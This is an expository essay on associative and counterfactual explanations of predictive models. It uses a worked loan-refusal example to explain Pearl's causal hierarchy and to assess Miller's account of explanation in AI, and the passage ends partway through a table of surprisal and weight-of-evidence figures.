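# Associative and Counterfactual Explanations of Predictive Models, and Miller's Account of Explanation in AI

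## Predictive models and three levels of reasoning about them

A predictive model is a function, usually learned from data, that takes recorded facts about a case and returns a prediction. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. Someone who wants to understand this prediction may want to know which facts on the form are common among the people the model refuses, and which are unusual for them. Or they may want to know what would have changed the decision, for example, whether the bank would have lent the money if the applicant had earned more.

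An associative explanation answers the first question using only how inputs and outcomes occur together. A counterfactual explanation answers the second by stating how the outcome would have differed had certain inputs been different. The computer scientist Tim Miller bases his account of explanation in AI on this distinction and relates it to the difference between asking what, how and why. The distinction is based on a theory of causal reasoning by another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, which has three levels rather than the two these questions suggest.

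### One refused loan

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 applicants and records three inputs for each: income (low or higher), housing (rents or owns) and whether the person has missed a payment in the past. An input, or feature, is a recorded property of a case that the model may use. Of the 800 applicants with a low income, 600 rent and 200 own a home. Of the 1,200 with a higher income, 300 rent and 900 own. A quarter of each of these four groups have missed a payment. The lender's model refuses exactly those applicants who have both a low income and a missed payment, and it ignores housing.

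| Income | Housing | Applicants | Missed a payment | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rents | 600 | 150 | 150 |
| Low | Owns | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Higher | Rents | 300 | 75 | 0 |
| Higher | Owns | 900 | 225 | 0 |
| All | | 2,000 | 500 | 200 |

Ana has a low income, has missed a payment and owns her home. The model refuses her, along with 49 other homeowners and 150 renters.

The model returns a prediction. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) writes this as ŷ = f(x), where x stands for the inputs and f for the model. Without the hat, y is the target, the fact in the world that the model is meant to predict. For a lender, the target is whether the applicant would repay the loan. The prediction can change without the target changing, and vice versa. Suppose the missed payment on Ana's file is a clerk's mistake. Correcting the file changes the prediction to "approve"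 but doesn't change the odds that she repays. If instead a rich aunt promises to cover Ana's instalments, the odds of repayment rise considerably, but the prediction stays the same because the model has no input for that promise. When Ana asks why she didn't get the loan, she is asking about the prediction.

### Seeing, doing, imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. Other authors call these levels layers, or rungs on a ladder of causation.

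The lowest level is association, which corresponds to the activity of seeing. It is typically expressed as P(y|x), the probability of y among the cases where one observes x. In Pearl's example, a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss as well. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, called this level "associative relationships", and an associative explanation uses only this level of reasoning. In Ana's case, one might ask how likely a refusal is, given that the applicant owns her home. This can be answered by counting. The model refuses 50 of the 1,100 owners, or 4.5%, compared with 10% of all applicants and 16.7% of renters, so Ana's refusal is unusual for a homeowner.

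The second level is intervention, or doing. The expression P(y|do(x)) stands for the probability of y when somebody sets x to a chosen value rather than observing it. Suppose a clerk changes the housing entry to "owns" on all 2,000 forms and runs the model again. The model refuses the same 200 people as before, so P(refuse|do(owns)) is 10%. With "rents" on every form, the figure is also 10%. Housing therefore did not cause the gap between owners and renters. The gap arose because people with low incomes mostly rent, and the model uses income.

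Pearl's full notation, P(y|do(x), z), includes other facts z about the case. With it, Ana can ask the more useful question of whether the model will still refuse her if she sells the house and rents before she applies again. With a low income and a missed payment on the form, the probability of refusal is 1.

Seeing and doing sometimes give the same result. Among applicants with a low income, the model refuses 25%. If the clerk writes "low" on every form, the model refuses the 500 people who have missed a payment, which is again 25%. The figures match because missed payments are equally common at both income levels, but someone who had only the first figure could not know that. Kaddour and colleagues give an example in which seeing and doing differ. The barometer reading on an espresso machine is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero does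 not change the pressure.

The top level, the counterfactual, involves imagining. Pearl writes P(y_x|x′, y′) for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was in fact y′. For example, he asks what Joe, a man with two years of college and a known salary, would be earning had he finished college. In Ana's case, the question is whether the model would have approved her had her income been higher, given that it was low, that she had missed a payment and that the model refused her. The model would have approved her with a higher income, but it would still have refused her had she been renting. Wu and Wang (2026) note in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that questions about interventions typically concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern something that has already happened.

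### Writing the causes down as equations

Pearl's device for giving all of these expressions a meaning is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts. There are background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables of interest; a function for each variable of interest, which fixes its value from the background variables and from other variables of interest; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Three equations carry most of the loan example:

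- income ← low if U₁ ≤ 0.4, otherwise higher
- housing ← owns if U₂ ≤ 0.25 (with a low income) or U₂ ≤ 0.75 (with a higher one), otherwise rents
- prediction ← refuse if income is low and there is a missed payment, otherwise approve

The background variables U₁ and U₂ are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One can think of U₂ as a person's reluctance to buy a house. A third draw gives each person a 25% chance of having missed a payment. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* that the arrows are assignments and should not be solved backwards like algebraic equations. For example, a low income and a missed payment together cause a refusal, but refusing someone does not lower their income.

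Each level corresponds to an operation on the equations. For association, we run the equations for the whole population and count the outcomes. For an intervention, we replace one equation with a constant, keep the others unchanged, and count again. A counterfactual takes three steps, which Kaddour and colleagues call abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means working out what the background values must have been, given what happened. Ana has a low income, so her U₁ is at most 0.4; she owns a home despite that income, so her U₂ is at most 0.25; and her third draw came up "missed". Action replaces the income equation with the value "higher". Prediction, in the narrower sense used here, runs the altered equations with Ana's own background values. Her U₂ is below 0.75, so she still owns her home. The payment is still missed, and the model approves her. Reasoning about an intervention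 skips abduction and uses the background of the whole population, so its answers concern groups, while a counterfactual can concern one person.

### What the data leave open

With the equations in hand, all three levels are a matter of computation. Most people who ask causal questions have only data.

Suppose an outsider learns only each applicant's housing and result, and finds that one in six renters and one in 22 owners were refused. A second lender that ignored income and refused people by lottery at exactly those rates would leave the same record. Owning a home lowers the risk of refusal at the second lender but makes no difference at Ana's. No number of such records would help the outsider tell the two lenders apart.

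Treating an association as a causal effect can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to some disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people show in this population, so most people who take the drug are people it helps. Among those who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone had to take it, and 40% would if nobody did, so the association is real but would be a dangerous basis for treating the whole population.

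At the third level, only about 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. Of those who survived without it, about 90% would have died had they taken it. These figures show that the doctors were choosing their patients rather well, which one would not have guessed from the survival rates or the effect of treating everybody.

Assigning the drug at random in an experiment lets researchers move from the first level to the second, but not to the third. As Pearl observes, they cannot repeat the trial without the drug on the subjects who already received it.

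Ana's house makes the difficulty concrete. Would she own a home if her income were higher? By the equations above, yes. But here is another story. The low-income owners live in villages where houses are cheap, and a better job would have taken every one of them to the city, where they would rent. To write this down, let people with higher incomes own a home when U₂ is above 0.25, instead of when it is at most 0.75. Three quarters of higher-income people still own and a quarter of low-income people still do. Even an experiment that raised and lowered incomes at random would find those same percentages under both stories. Only the answer about Ana changes: with a higher income she is an owner in one and a renter in the other. (Her refusal does not hang on this, since the model ignores housing. If it gave housing any weight, it could.)

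The trick adapts a pair of models that Bareinboim and colleagues use, in which a treatment has no effect on the survival rate in a trial. The models differ on whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have survived without it. Wu and Wang make the general point in terms of distributions. We can learn from a randomised trial how outcomes are distributed with the treatment and without it, but not how the two outcomes are related in the same person.

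### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such pairs are the normal case. Their causal hierarchy theorem, put informally, is that the three levels stay distinct for almost every structural causal model, meaning that other models match it on everything at a lower level but differ from it on something at a higher level. "Almost every" means that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that a higher level collapses into a lower one is zero. Answering a question at one level therefore requires knowledge from that level or a higher one. Higher-level knowledge is enough because anyone who can answer every counterfactual question can also answer the questions about interventions and associations.

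Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures in bits how much the lower levels leave undetermined about the higher ones. In one construction, a coin flip sets the first variable in a tree, and every other variable copies its parent. Whatever the shape of the tree, an observer sees all zeros half the time and all ones the other half. With ten variables, a billion different trees fit these observations. Interventions distinguish the trees, because forcing a variable to zero also forces its descendants to zero and leaves the other variables unaffected. Emadi uses other families of models for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. In these, even a complete set of experiments, fixing any variables at any values, leaves a number of possible counterfactual answers that doubles with every two variables added.

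The theorem concerns what data can establish without assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that it does not rule out causal inference. If we know which variables depend directly on which, observation is often enough to work out the effect of an intervention. But Ibeling and Icard (2021) show in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to justify, in general, inferring counterfactuals from experiments. Support for such an assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as an understanding of the mechanism.

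The line between the second and third levels is also less sharp than Pearl's remark about re-running trials suggests. Researchers commonly held that no experiment could sample from a counterfactual distribution. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, ask which of these distributions an experimenter can sample from. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) frames the test as whether physical operations can produce the required samples, including the dependence among counterfactuals for the same unit. The level of some quantities also depends on the convention used. Wu and Wang place the average effect of a treatment on the people who took it at the second level, though in Pearl's notation it can count as third-level.

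Counterfactual questions about a loan model are unusually easy to answer because the lender has the equation. An employee can re-enter Ana's form with a higher income and read the result, and since the model is deterministic, there is no hidden background to reconstruct. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) makes a related argument about language models. Because of their structure, observational and counterfactual distributions take the same form when one conditions only on the variable at the root of the process, although they still mean different things.

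Editing a form, however, is not quite a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) warn in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* that "counterfactual explanation" in explainable AI research usually refers to the smallest change in an input that changes the prediction. That leaves out whatever else in Ana's life a higher income would have changed, including her housing, though the omission is harmless with this model.

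The lender has no equation it can run to compute the target. Whether Ana would have repaid, and whether a higher income would have made her more likely to repay, are questions about the world, and the lender's records of past borrowers are first-level data.

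## Miller's what, how and why questions, and his case for causes over statistics

Researchers who build tools for explaining models have mostly relied on their own sense of what makes an explanation good. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) sought to replace this intuition with what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already know about how people explain things to one another. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications for the survey, which went online in 2017 and appeared in a journal in 2019. It covers everyday explanation, in which an explainer tells another party, the explainee, why a particular event or decision came about. Miller and two colleagues had earlier compared the situation to inmates running an asylum, arguing that the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation of it helps anyone else.

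Miller reports four main findings. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the alternative they had in mind, which he calls the foil, shapes the answer they want. They rarely expect a complete list of causes, and instead select one or two, with certain biases. Explanation is social, so a good explainer considers what the other person already believes. The fourth finding is headed "probabilities probably don't matter", but Miller's claim is milder than the heading. He writes that truth and likelihood matter, but that citing causes works better than citing probabilities, and that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless they are also given a causal explanation for it.

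### Attribution and explanation

Miller argues that much work on explaining AI systems stops at causal attribution, working out what caused an event. Explaining the event also requires selecting among those causes and communicating them to another person. A log of every value the lender's program read and every test it ran on Ana's form would be causal attribution. If Ana knows that her income counts as low but doesn't know that her file shows a missed payment, telling her about the missed payment explains the refusal to her and telling her about her income doesn't, although both were necessary for the refusal.

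Even small events have too many causes to list. For a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, the psychologist Denis Hilton drew a causal chain of more than 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a partner who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants chose causes they thought the partner didn't already know.

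Listing every detail can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also received irrelevant details about David made less extreme predictions. In a follow-up, the experimenters told some participants that the details had been chosen at random, and the effect disappeared. People apparently assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning things. An explanation that lists every input could similarly lead people to give the important ones too little weight.

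Builders of explanation systems seem to have taken up little of this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of 34 such systems published between 2019 and 2021. Interactive explanation, in which the system adapts to the user, contributed most to people's understanding, but builders used it least.

### Three kinds of question

Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He also gives a table that sorts explanatory questions into three classes, "what", "how" and "why", based on Pearl's three levels. The last column of the table below applies each class to the loan example.

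| Question | Reasoning | Miller's description | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Associative | "Reason about which unobserved events could have occurred given the observed events" | The model refused this applicant. Does she rent? |
| How? | Interventionist | "Simulate a change in the situation to see if the event still happens" | Will the model still refuse Ana if her form shows a higher income? |
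| Why? | Counterfactual | "Simulating alternative causes to see whether the event still happens" | Why did the model refuse Ana, when she expected a loan? |

A how-question may call for some associative reasoning, and a why-question calls for both associative and interventionist reasoning, so Miller considers "why" the hardest.

Miller has three classes of question, and dividing explanations into associative and counterfactual leaves out his how-questions. The omission matters because he counts what-if questions among them. In his table, "What if my income were higher?" is a how-question, while many other researchers would call the answer a counterfactual explanation. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates counterfactual explanation with a doctor who asks whether a system would still recommend the same treatment if the patient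 had a high risk of cardiovascular disease. It lists contrastive explanation separately, with the example of a doctor who asks why to give a new drug rather than the usual one. Miller would class the question about cardiovascular risk as a how-question and the one about the drugs as a why-question.

His classification of "what if" questions makes sense when they are about the future, since *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) treats those as interventions. But "what if" questions can also be about the past. Carloni and colleagues give "What if I had done?" as a typical question on Pearl's top level, and Ana's "What if I had earned more?" belongs there too.

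Miller's classes differ from Pearl's levels in other ways too. At the level of association, Pearl's typical question is how seeing one thing should change one's belief in another, such as how a symptom should change a doctor's belief that a patient has a disease, and the answer is a probability. Miller's example is "What event happened?", which is a question of fact and requires associative reasoning only if nobody observed the event.

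Miller's "how" class departs further from Pearl's levels. Pearl's example of an intervention question is whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache. Miller's example is "How did that event happen?", which one answers by finding the causes whose removal would have prevented the event. This question is about an event that has already happened, and Kaddour and colleagues' version of Pearl's table puts such questions (was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?) at the counterfactual level. Miller's descriptions of "how" and "why" are hard to tell apart, since both consist of simulating a change and checking whether the event still happens.

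The overlap doesn't matter for the lender's model, because editing Ana's form gives the same answer for her last application as for her next one. It would matter if the model involved chance. Suppose the lender also drew a lottery number for every application, refused one in ten on that basis alone, and kept a record of the draws. If Ana had a higher income, her next application would have a 10% chance of being refused. Whether her last application would have been approved with that income depends on the number the lender drew for it, which is on record.

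The line between "what" and the other two classes is firmer. Someone who reasons only by association cannot tell a cause from its effect, as Ganguly and colleagues point out, and so cannot answer a why-question. This limits the explainer, but not necessarily the thing being explained. According to Carloni and colleagues, Pearl places conventional classification and regression at the associative level. Even if the lender's model had learned only associations, we could still find out why it refused Ana by running it with other inputs and seeing what it returns.

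### Surprising inputs and abnormal causes

An associative explanation might tell Ana which of her inputs are surprising given the outcome. Miller does not use that phrase, but the idea fits his associative class because it compares what the form shows with what one would infer from the outcome. Here the refusal is the observed event and the applicant's housing is the unobserved one. Of the 200 people the model refuses, 150 rent, so somebody who knew only that the model had refused Ana should be 75% confident that she rents, and learning that she owns her home would surprise them.

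Miller comes closest to the phrase in a passage on the computer scientist David Leake, who proposed nine criteria for evaluating explanations. One of them, distinctiveness, favours surprising causes, and Miller equates it with abnormality. He illustrates abnormality with the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. People prefer the explanation "because of faulty seals" to "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", since every launch has oxygen and most have sound seals.

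This is a different kind of surprise. Faulty seals are unusual among launches in general but expected in a shuttle that has exploded. Ana's missed payment is similar, because only a quarter of all applicants have one, but everyone the model refuses does. Ana also owns her house, as do 55% of all applicants but only a quarter of those the model refuses. Someone looking for abnormal causes would therefore pick the missed payment, while someone looking for inputs that are surprising given the outcome would pick the house, which the model ignores.

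### A spider, a beetle and an octopus

Miller illustrates the survey with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A user asks it four questions. Miller does not assign them to his three classes, and a question's first word is a poor guide to the reasoning behind the answer.

The user begins by asking why the program labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle. This why-question states its foil, a beetle, so it calls for counterfactual reasoning. The answer is that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. That provides only part of the counterfactual reasoning. In Miller's list of features, spiders and beetles also differ in how many eyes and wings they have and in whether their eyes are compound. The dialogue doesn't establish whether the program would have returned "beetle" for a wingless animal with eight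 eyes and six legs, so the leg count may or may not have decided the label.

Next the user asks why the program inferred eight legs instead of six, and the program highlights the legs it counted. This is worded as a "why" question, but the answer describes a process and better fits "How did that event happen?" A properly interventionist answer would also show that covering two of the legs lowers the count to six.

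"How do you know that spiders have eight legs?" sounds like a how-question, but the answer given is purely associative: almost all the eight-legged animals in the training data were labelled "spider". The answer also reverses the association, because it gives the share of eight-legged animals that are spiders, while the question is about the share of spiders that have eight legs. These shares can be very different. For example, everyone the lender's model refuses has a low income, but the model refuses only a quarter of people with low incomes.

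Finally, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the program did not choose that label. The answer is that its function is to classify only arthropods. This why-question involves an unusual counterfactual, because getting the label "octopus" would have required changing the program rather than the picture.

### The argument for causes

Miller never numbers the steps, but his case for ranking causes above statistics comes down to this:

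1. An explanation is an answer to a why-question.
2. A why-question asks for causes.
3. Associations do not settle what the causes are.
4. Therefore an association alone does not say why, and so does not explain.

Miller takes his definition of explanation from earlier philosophers, including David Lewis and Peter Lipton. For causes, he favours a definition by Joseph Halpern and Pearl. Roughly, some facts are an actual cause of an event if the facts and the event both occurred, the event would not have occurred had the facts been different, and the facts include nothing irrelevant. Ana's low income and her missed payment each pass this test. Owning a home fails it, because the model would also have refused her as a renter. The test is counterfactual, which is why Miller pairs "why" with counterfactual reasoning. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, later added foils to the kind of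 equations Halpern and Pearl use. The causal hierarchy theorem strongly supports Miller's premise about associations.

For example, a student who asks her teacher why she got only 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students scored around 50%. Explaining why most students did so badly would help, but it would help more to explain her own score.

The other example, from John and Susan Josephson, concerns a bag of red balls. Somebody draws a ball and asks why it is red. "All the balls in the bag are red" is a bad answer, and "somebody painted it" is a better one. But if the question is why a red ball came out of the bag, the generalisation is a good answer, because filling a bag with only red balls causes people to draw red ones. A statistic can therefore explain an event when it describes the set-up that produced it. For example, the lender's model refuses 10% of applicants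 because 40% of them have a low income and a quarter of those have missed a payment. This is a good explanation of the refusal rate, but it doesn't explain why the model refused Ana.

### The evidence Miller cites

In the 1960s the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people explain an event statistically, by looking for whatever is present when it occurs and absent when it does not. According to Miller, later experiments found many problems with this covariation model. For example, people can identify a cause from a single case, where no covariation can be observed. Most researchers no longer accept covariation as a theory of everyday explanation, though Miller grants that people make some use of it.

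An experiment by Leshinskaya and Thompson-Schill supports that mixed conclusion. Participants experienced a stream of events in which some events reliably predicted others, without being told to look for causes. They did not spontaneously see the predictive pairs as cause and effect, but the regularities did influence their answers when the experimenters later asked for causal judgements. People seem to use associations as evidence about causes once they have a causal question in mind.

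Miller next cites as evidence experiments by Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham on how people connect a kind of thing with its properties. People find it natural to say that an animal barks because it is a dog, but much less natural to say that a building is red because it is a barn, even though barns are typically red. Participants also thought that something was wrong with a watch that did not tell the time, but not with a barn that was not red. In that comparison the researchers used properties that were equally common in their kinds, so frequency cannot explain the difference.

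Haward, Wagner and colleagues (2018), in *The development of principled connections and kind representations*, found the same pattern in young children. They asked 43 children aged four and five, 33 aged six and seven, and 36 adults whether something was wrong with a thing that lacked a typical property. In another experiment, children and adults explained why things have the properties they do. All the age groups distinguished the two sorts of property equally sharply.

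These results are good evidence that a strong statistical connection is not enough for an explanation, but weaker evidence that people want a cause. In *Representation of Principled Connections*, Prasada and Dillingham (2009) hold that people represent the connection between dogs and barking differently from both statistical and causal connections. "Because it is a dog" cites the kind of animal it is, not an event or mechanism that made it bark.

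Miller supports the link between causes and counterfactuals with an eye-tracking study by Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues. Participants made causal judgements about two colliding balls. In some scenes a ball went through a gate, in others it just missed, and in others it missed by a long way. Participants' eyes followed the path the ball would have taken without the collision. This strongly supports the idea that people judge causes by simulating what would otherwise have happened. But the study did not offer participants a statistical explanation to accept or reject, and they could watch the whole mechanism at work, which Ana cannot.

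Some of Miller's discussion of probability addresses a separate question, whether people prefer the explanation that is most likely to be true. They often don't. In one experiment, participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight and was tired and nauseous. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had stopped exercising and caught two separate illnesses. That preference could still be good probabilistic reasoning, since three separate causes are unlikely to occur together.

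Tania Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment in which the combination of causes was more likely than the single cause. Participants chose the simple explanation when they did not know how common the diseases were. When they had that information, they still leaned towards it, but less, and less again when Lombrozo gave them the probability of the combination. So people are poor at combining probabilities but do respond to them, and "probably don't matter" overstates the finding. These experiments also do not show whether a statistic can stand in for a cause.

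### Objections to the premises

Some researchers use the word "explanation" for more than answers to why-questions. The nine types that Chari and colleagues catalogue include statistical explanations, which answer questions such as what percentage of similar patients recovered after a treatment, and case-based explanations, which point to earlier cases where the system made the same recommendation. Miller himself counts what-questions as explanatory in his table. His conclusion that associations do not explain therefore follows partly from how he defines the word. But even someone who rejects his definition can accept that an association does not answer Ana's question, which begins with "why".

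The premise that why-questions ask for causes has clear counterexamples. *Non-causal Explanations in the Humanities* takes one from a linguistics textbook. Suppose that Joe must be crazy or lying, and that he isn't crazy. Why does it follow that he is lying? It follows because whenever at least one of two things is true and the first is false, the second must be true. This answers the question without citing a cause. Explanations of properties can also be hard to classify. In *‘Emeralds are expensive because they are rare’*, Heussen and Hampton found that people regularly explained one property of a thing by citing another, for instance that axes are dangerous because they are sharp. It is debatable whether sharpness causes the danger or is what the danger consists in.

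Miller excludes non-causal explanations from his survey, which is reasonable for a survey but does not justify the general premise. It is also not obvious that explanations of predictive models are causal. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* argues that machine-learning systems are primarily mathematical, even though a computer chip performs the calculations through causal processes. On this view, the lender's rule returns "refuse" for Ana's inputs much as squaring three returns nine. The dispute makes little difference to Ana, because the rule returns "approve" with a higher income whether one takes that as a fact about a function or about the bank's computer.

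Nearly every why-question asks for a cause if "cause" is used as broadly as in Aristotle's scheme, which recognises four kinds. Miller adopts this scheme and applies it to the question of why a pen contains ink. One can answer that the pen is made of a material that keeps the ink from leaking out, that it is a pen and pens contain ink, that somebody filled it, or that pens are for writing. But the claim that associations leave causes open uses Pearl's narrower sense, in which a cause is something that would make a difference if one changed it. The argument works only if "cause" means the same thing throughout, and with the narrower meaning it covers questions like Ana's but not why-questions in general.

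A further objection is that not every "why" comes with a foil. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber hold that some why-questions are about a plain fact, with no alternative in mind. People ask these out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, whereas contrastive questions typically arise when something unexpected happens. A good answer to a plain-fact question follows an unbroken causal chain through time. For example, a trainee at the bank who just wants to learn how applications are processed might ask why the model refused Ana. The trainee would want to hear how the program read the form, checked the income and then checked the payments.

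Van Bouwel and Weber's point is consistent with the demand for causes, and if anything the trainee wants more causes than Ana does. But it weakens the link between "why" and counterfactual reasoning, since an account of the steps need not mention any alternative. Checking that each step was a cause would still require imagining what would have happened without it.

The premise that associations do not determine the causes also has an exception, and the lender's model is one. Suppose an outsider has complete records of all three inputs and the result for every applicant, and also knows that the model has no other inputs and that its predictions do not alter the form. The outsider can then work out the exact rule from the records, but only because of this causal knowledge. This would not work for a model with hundreds of inputs, since most combinations of values would never appear in the records.

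### Explanation by statistics

Philosophers have also proposed theories in which regularities or statistics do explain. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) reviews several. The classical theory, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948, holds that explaining a fact means deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow can be deduced from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, using trigonometry. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow.

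The problem is that the deduction also works in reverse. From a ten-metre shadow and the same angle, one can deduce that the pole is ten metres high, but the shadow does not explain the pole's height, which was set by the workshop that made it. Statistical versions of the theory replace the deduction with a high probability, and they have the same problem, because an effect can make its cause highly probable.

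Wesley Salmon's account of statistical relevance is harder to dismiss. On this account, an explanation divides a population in the way that is most informative about the probability of the outcome. In the lender example, the refusal rate is 100% among applicants with both a low income and a missed payment, and zero among all other applicants. Dividing these groups further into owners and renters does not change the rates, so Salmon's method excludes housing. It therefore identifies exactly the two inputs that the model uses, without referring to causes.

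But the records could also include a column showing who received a refusal letter. The model refused everyone who has a letter and nobody else, so the letters are as informative about its decisions as income and payment record together. No one would accept that the model refused Ana because she got a letter. As with the flagpole, we can rule out the letters only if we already know that the refusals caused them.

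Schuster and Boge defend a pluralist view on which the best type of explanation depends on the question and the context, so they do not dismiss the statistical accounts. Miller calls the deductive and statistical models inadequate as theories of everyday explanation, but he does not make that claim about science. Salmon's answer could satisfy an analyst who wants to know which groups of applicants the model refuses most often, though it would not satisfy Ana.

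### Asking for evidence

"Why do you believe it is a spider?" can be a request for evidence. *The role of prosody in interpreting causality in English discourse* describes two uses of causal language. One connects events in the world, as when an earthquake brings buildings down. The other gives a reason for a conclusion, as when someone concludes that the neighbours must be at home because their car is in the driveway. The car's presence supports the conclusion but did not cause the neighbours to be at home. The same sentence can serve either purpose, as in an example Miller takes from Antaki and Leudar, "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This explains the heat to someone who has felt the water, but is an argument for someone who doubts that the water is hot.

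Miller distinguishes justifications from explanations. A justification tells people why a decision is good, but it need not describe how anyone or anything arrived at the decision, which an explanation must do. Associations are well suited to justification, since eight legs are good evidence for a spider if nearly all eight-legged arthropods are spiders. Miller proposed in 2023 that systems should offer people evidence for and against the options before them. Evidence can also be part of an explanation. Turri, in *Reasons and Basing in Commonsense Epistemology*, reports two experiments on how people ordinarily think about reasons, and the results support the view that the reasons for which someone holds a belief are among its causes. When the evidence that supports a belief also produced it, one answer can both justify and explain the belief.

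The two differ when the evidence played no part in the decision. Suppose that renters at Ana's bank default more often than owners, and a bank official cites this to defend refusing a renter. The higher default rate may well be a good reason for caution, but it is not why the model refused him, because the model doesn't use housing status. Miller observes that an explainer who wants someone's trust may do better with a convincing account than with the true cause. If the official convinced this renter, he might buy a house and apply again, and the model would refuse him again.

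## Associative explanation: surprising inputs and the weight of evidence

An official who cites evidence for a refusal should be able to say how strong the evidence is. Counting how often each input occurs with each outcome is enough to work this out. The same counts show which of Ana's inputs are unusual for someone the model refused. The two calculations give different answers, and neither identifies the inputs the model uses.

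### Where surprise comes in

When Ana asks why the model refused her, the refusal itself surprises her. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described abduction, a form of reasoning that begins with such a surprise. Somebody observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be expected if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that it is true. Ana would expect a refusal if her file showed a missed payment, so she has reason to suspect that it does. She can only suspect this, because she would also expect a refusal from a bank that never lends to people with low incomes.

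Surprise seems to make people want explanations. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) described to 33 people a kitchen robot that did something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher before it had collected the cups. Each additional point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds that a participant wanted an explanation by 3.3. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6), and participants were reacting to written scenarios rather than a real robot.

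An outcome can be surprising for reasons other than low probability. Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, argue that outcomes surprise us when they are hard to explain. Their participants read short stories, such as one about a woman whose skin turns red after a swim or, in another version, turquoise. On a seven-point scale of surprise, they rated outcomes like the turquoise skin 5.73 on average and the more familiar ones 3.92. That difference could be due to probability, since turquoise skin is also rarer, but participants who first had to think of an explanation gave lower ratings (4.40) than those who first answered comprehension questions (5.27), although both groups read the same stories. A second experiment, with 60 students, found both effects again.

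Someone who already knows the outcome can also be surprised by one of the inputs. For example, anyone who knew only that the model had refused Ana would be surprised by her house.

People also tend to pick abnormal events as causes, as with the faulty seals on Challenger, though an abnormal event is not quite the same as an improbable one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones who died in a car accident on his way home, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Participants who read that he had taken an unusual route tended to change the route, and those who read that he had left early tended to change the time. They did not simply change the least probable event in the story.

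### Surprisal and the weight of evidence

In information theory, an event's surprisal measures how surprising it is and equals minus the logarithm of its probability. If the logarithm is to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of 0 bits, and an event with a probability of one in four has a surprisal of 2 bits.

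Of the 200 people the model refuses, 50 own a home, so owning a home has a probability of 0.25 given a refusal and a surprisal of 2 bits. Among all applicants, the probability is 0.55 and the surprisal is only 0.86 bits. Everyone the model refuses has a low income and a missed payment, so these inputs have a surprisal of 0 bits given a refusal. Owning a home is therefore the only surprising input for a refused applicant like Ana.

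An input that is surprising given a refusal can still be strong evidence of a refusal. Suppose the lender also recorded court judgments for debt, and that 1 in 100 refused applicants had a judgment, compared with 1 in 10,000 approved applicants. A judgment would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits given a refusal, far more than that of Ana's house. But it would be 100 times as common among the refused as among the approved, so anyone who saw a judgment on a form should strongly suspect a refusal.

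The weight of evidence takes both outcomes into account. The statistician I. J. Good popularised it from 1950 onwards, though the idea goes back to Peirce. For evidence e, a hypothesis h and an alternative h′, it is log [P(e|h) / P(e|h′)]. This equals the surprisal of the evidence under the alternative minus its surprisal under the hypothesis. In the table, h is that the model refused the applicant, h′ is that it approved them, and all figures are in bits.

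| Input | Surprisal among all applicants | Surprisal among the refused | Surprisal among the approved | Weight of evidence for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1.32 | 0 | 1.58 | +1.58 |
| Missed payment | 2 | 0 | 2.58 | +2.58 |
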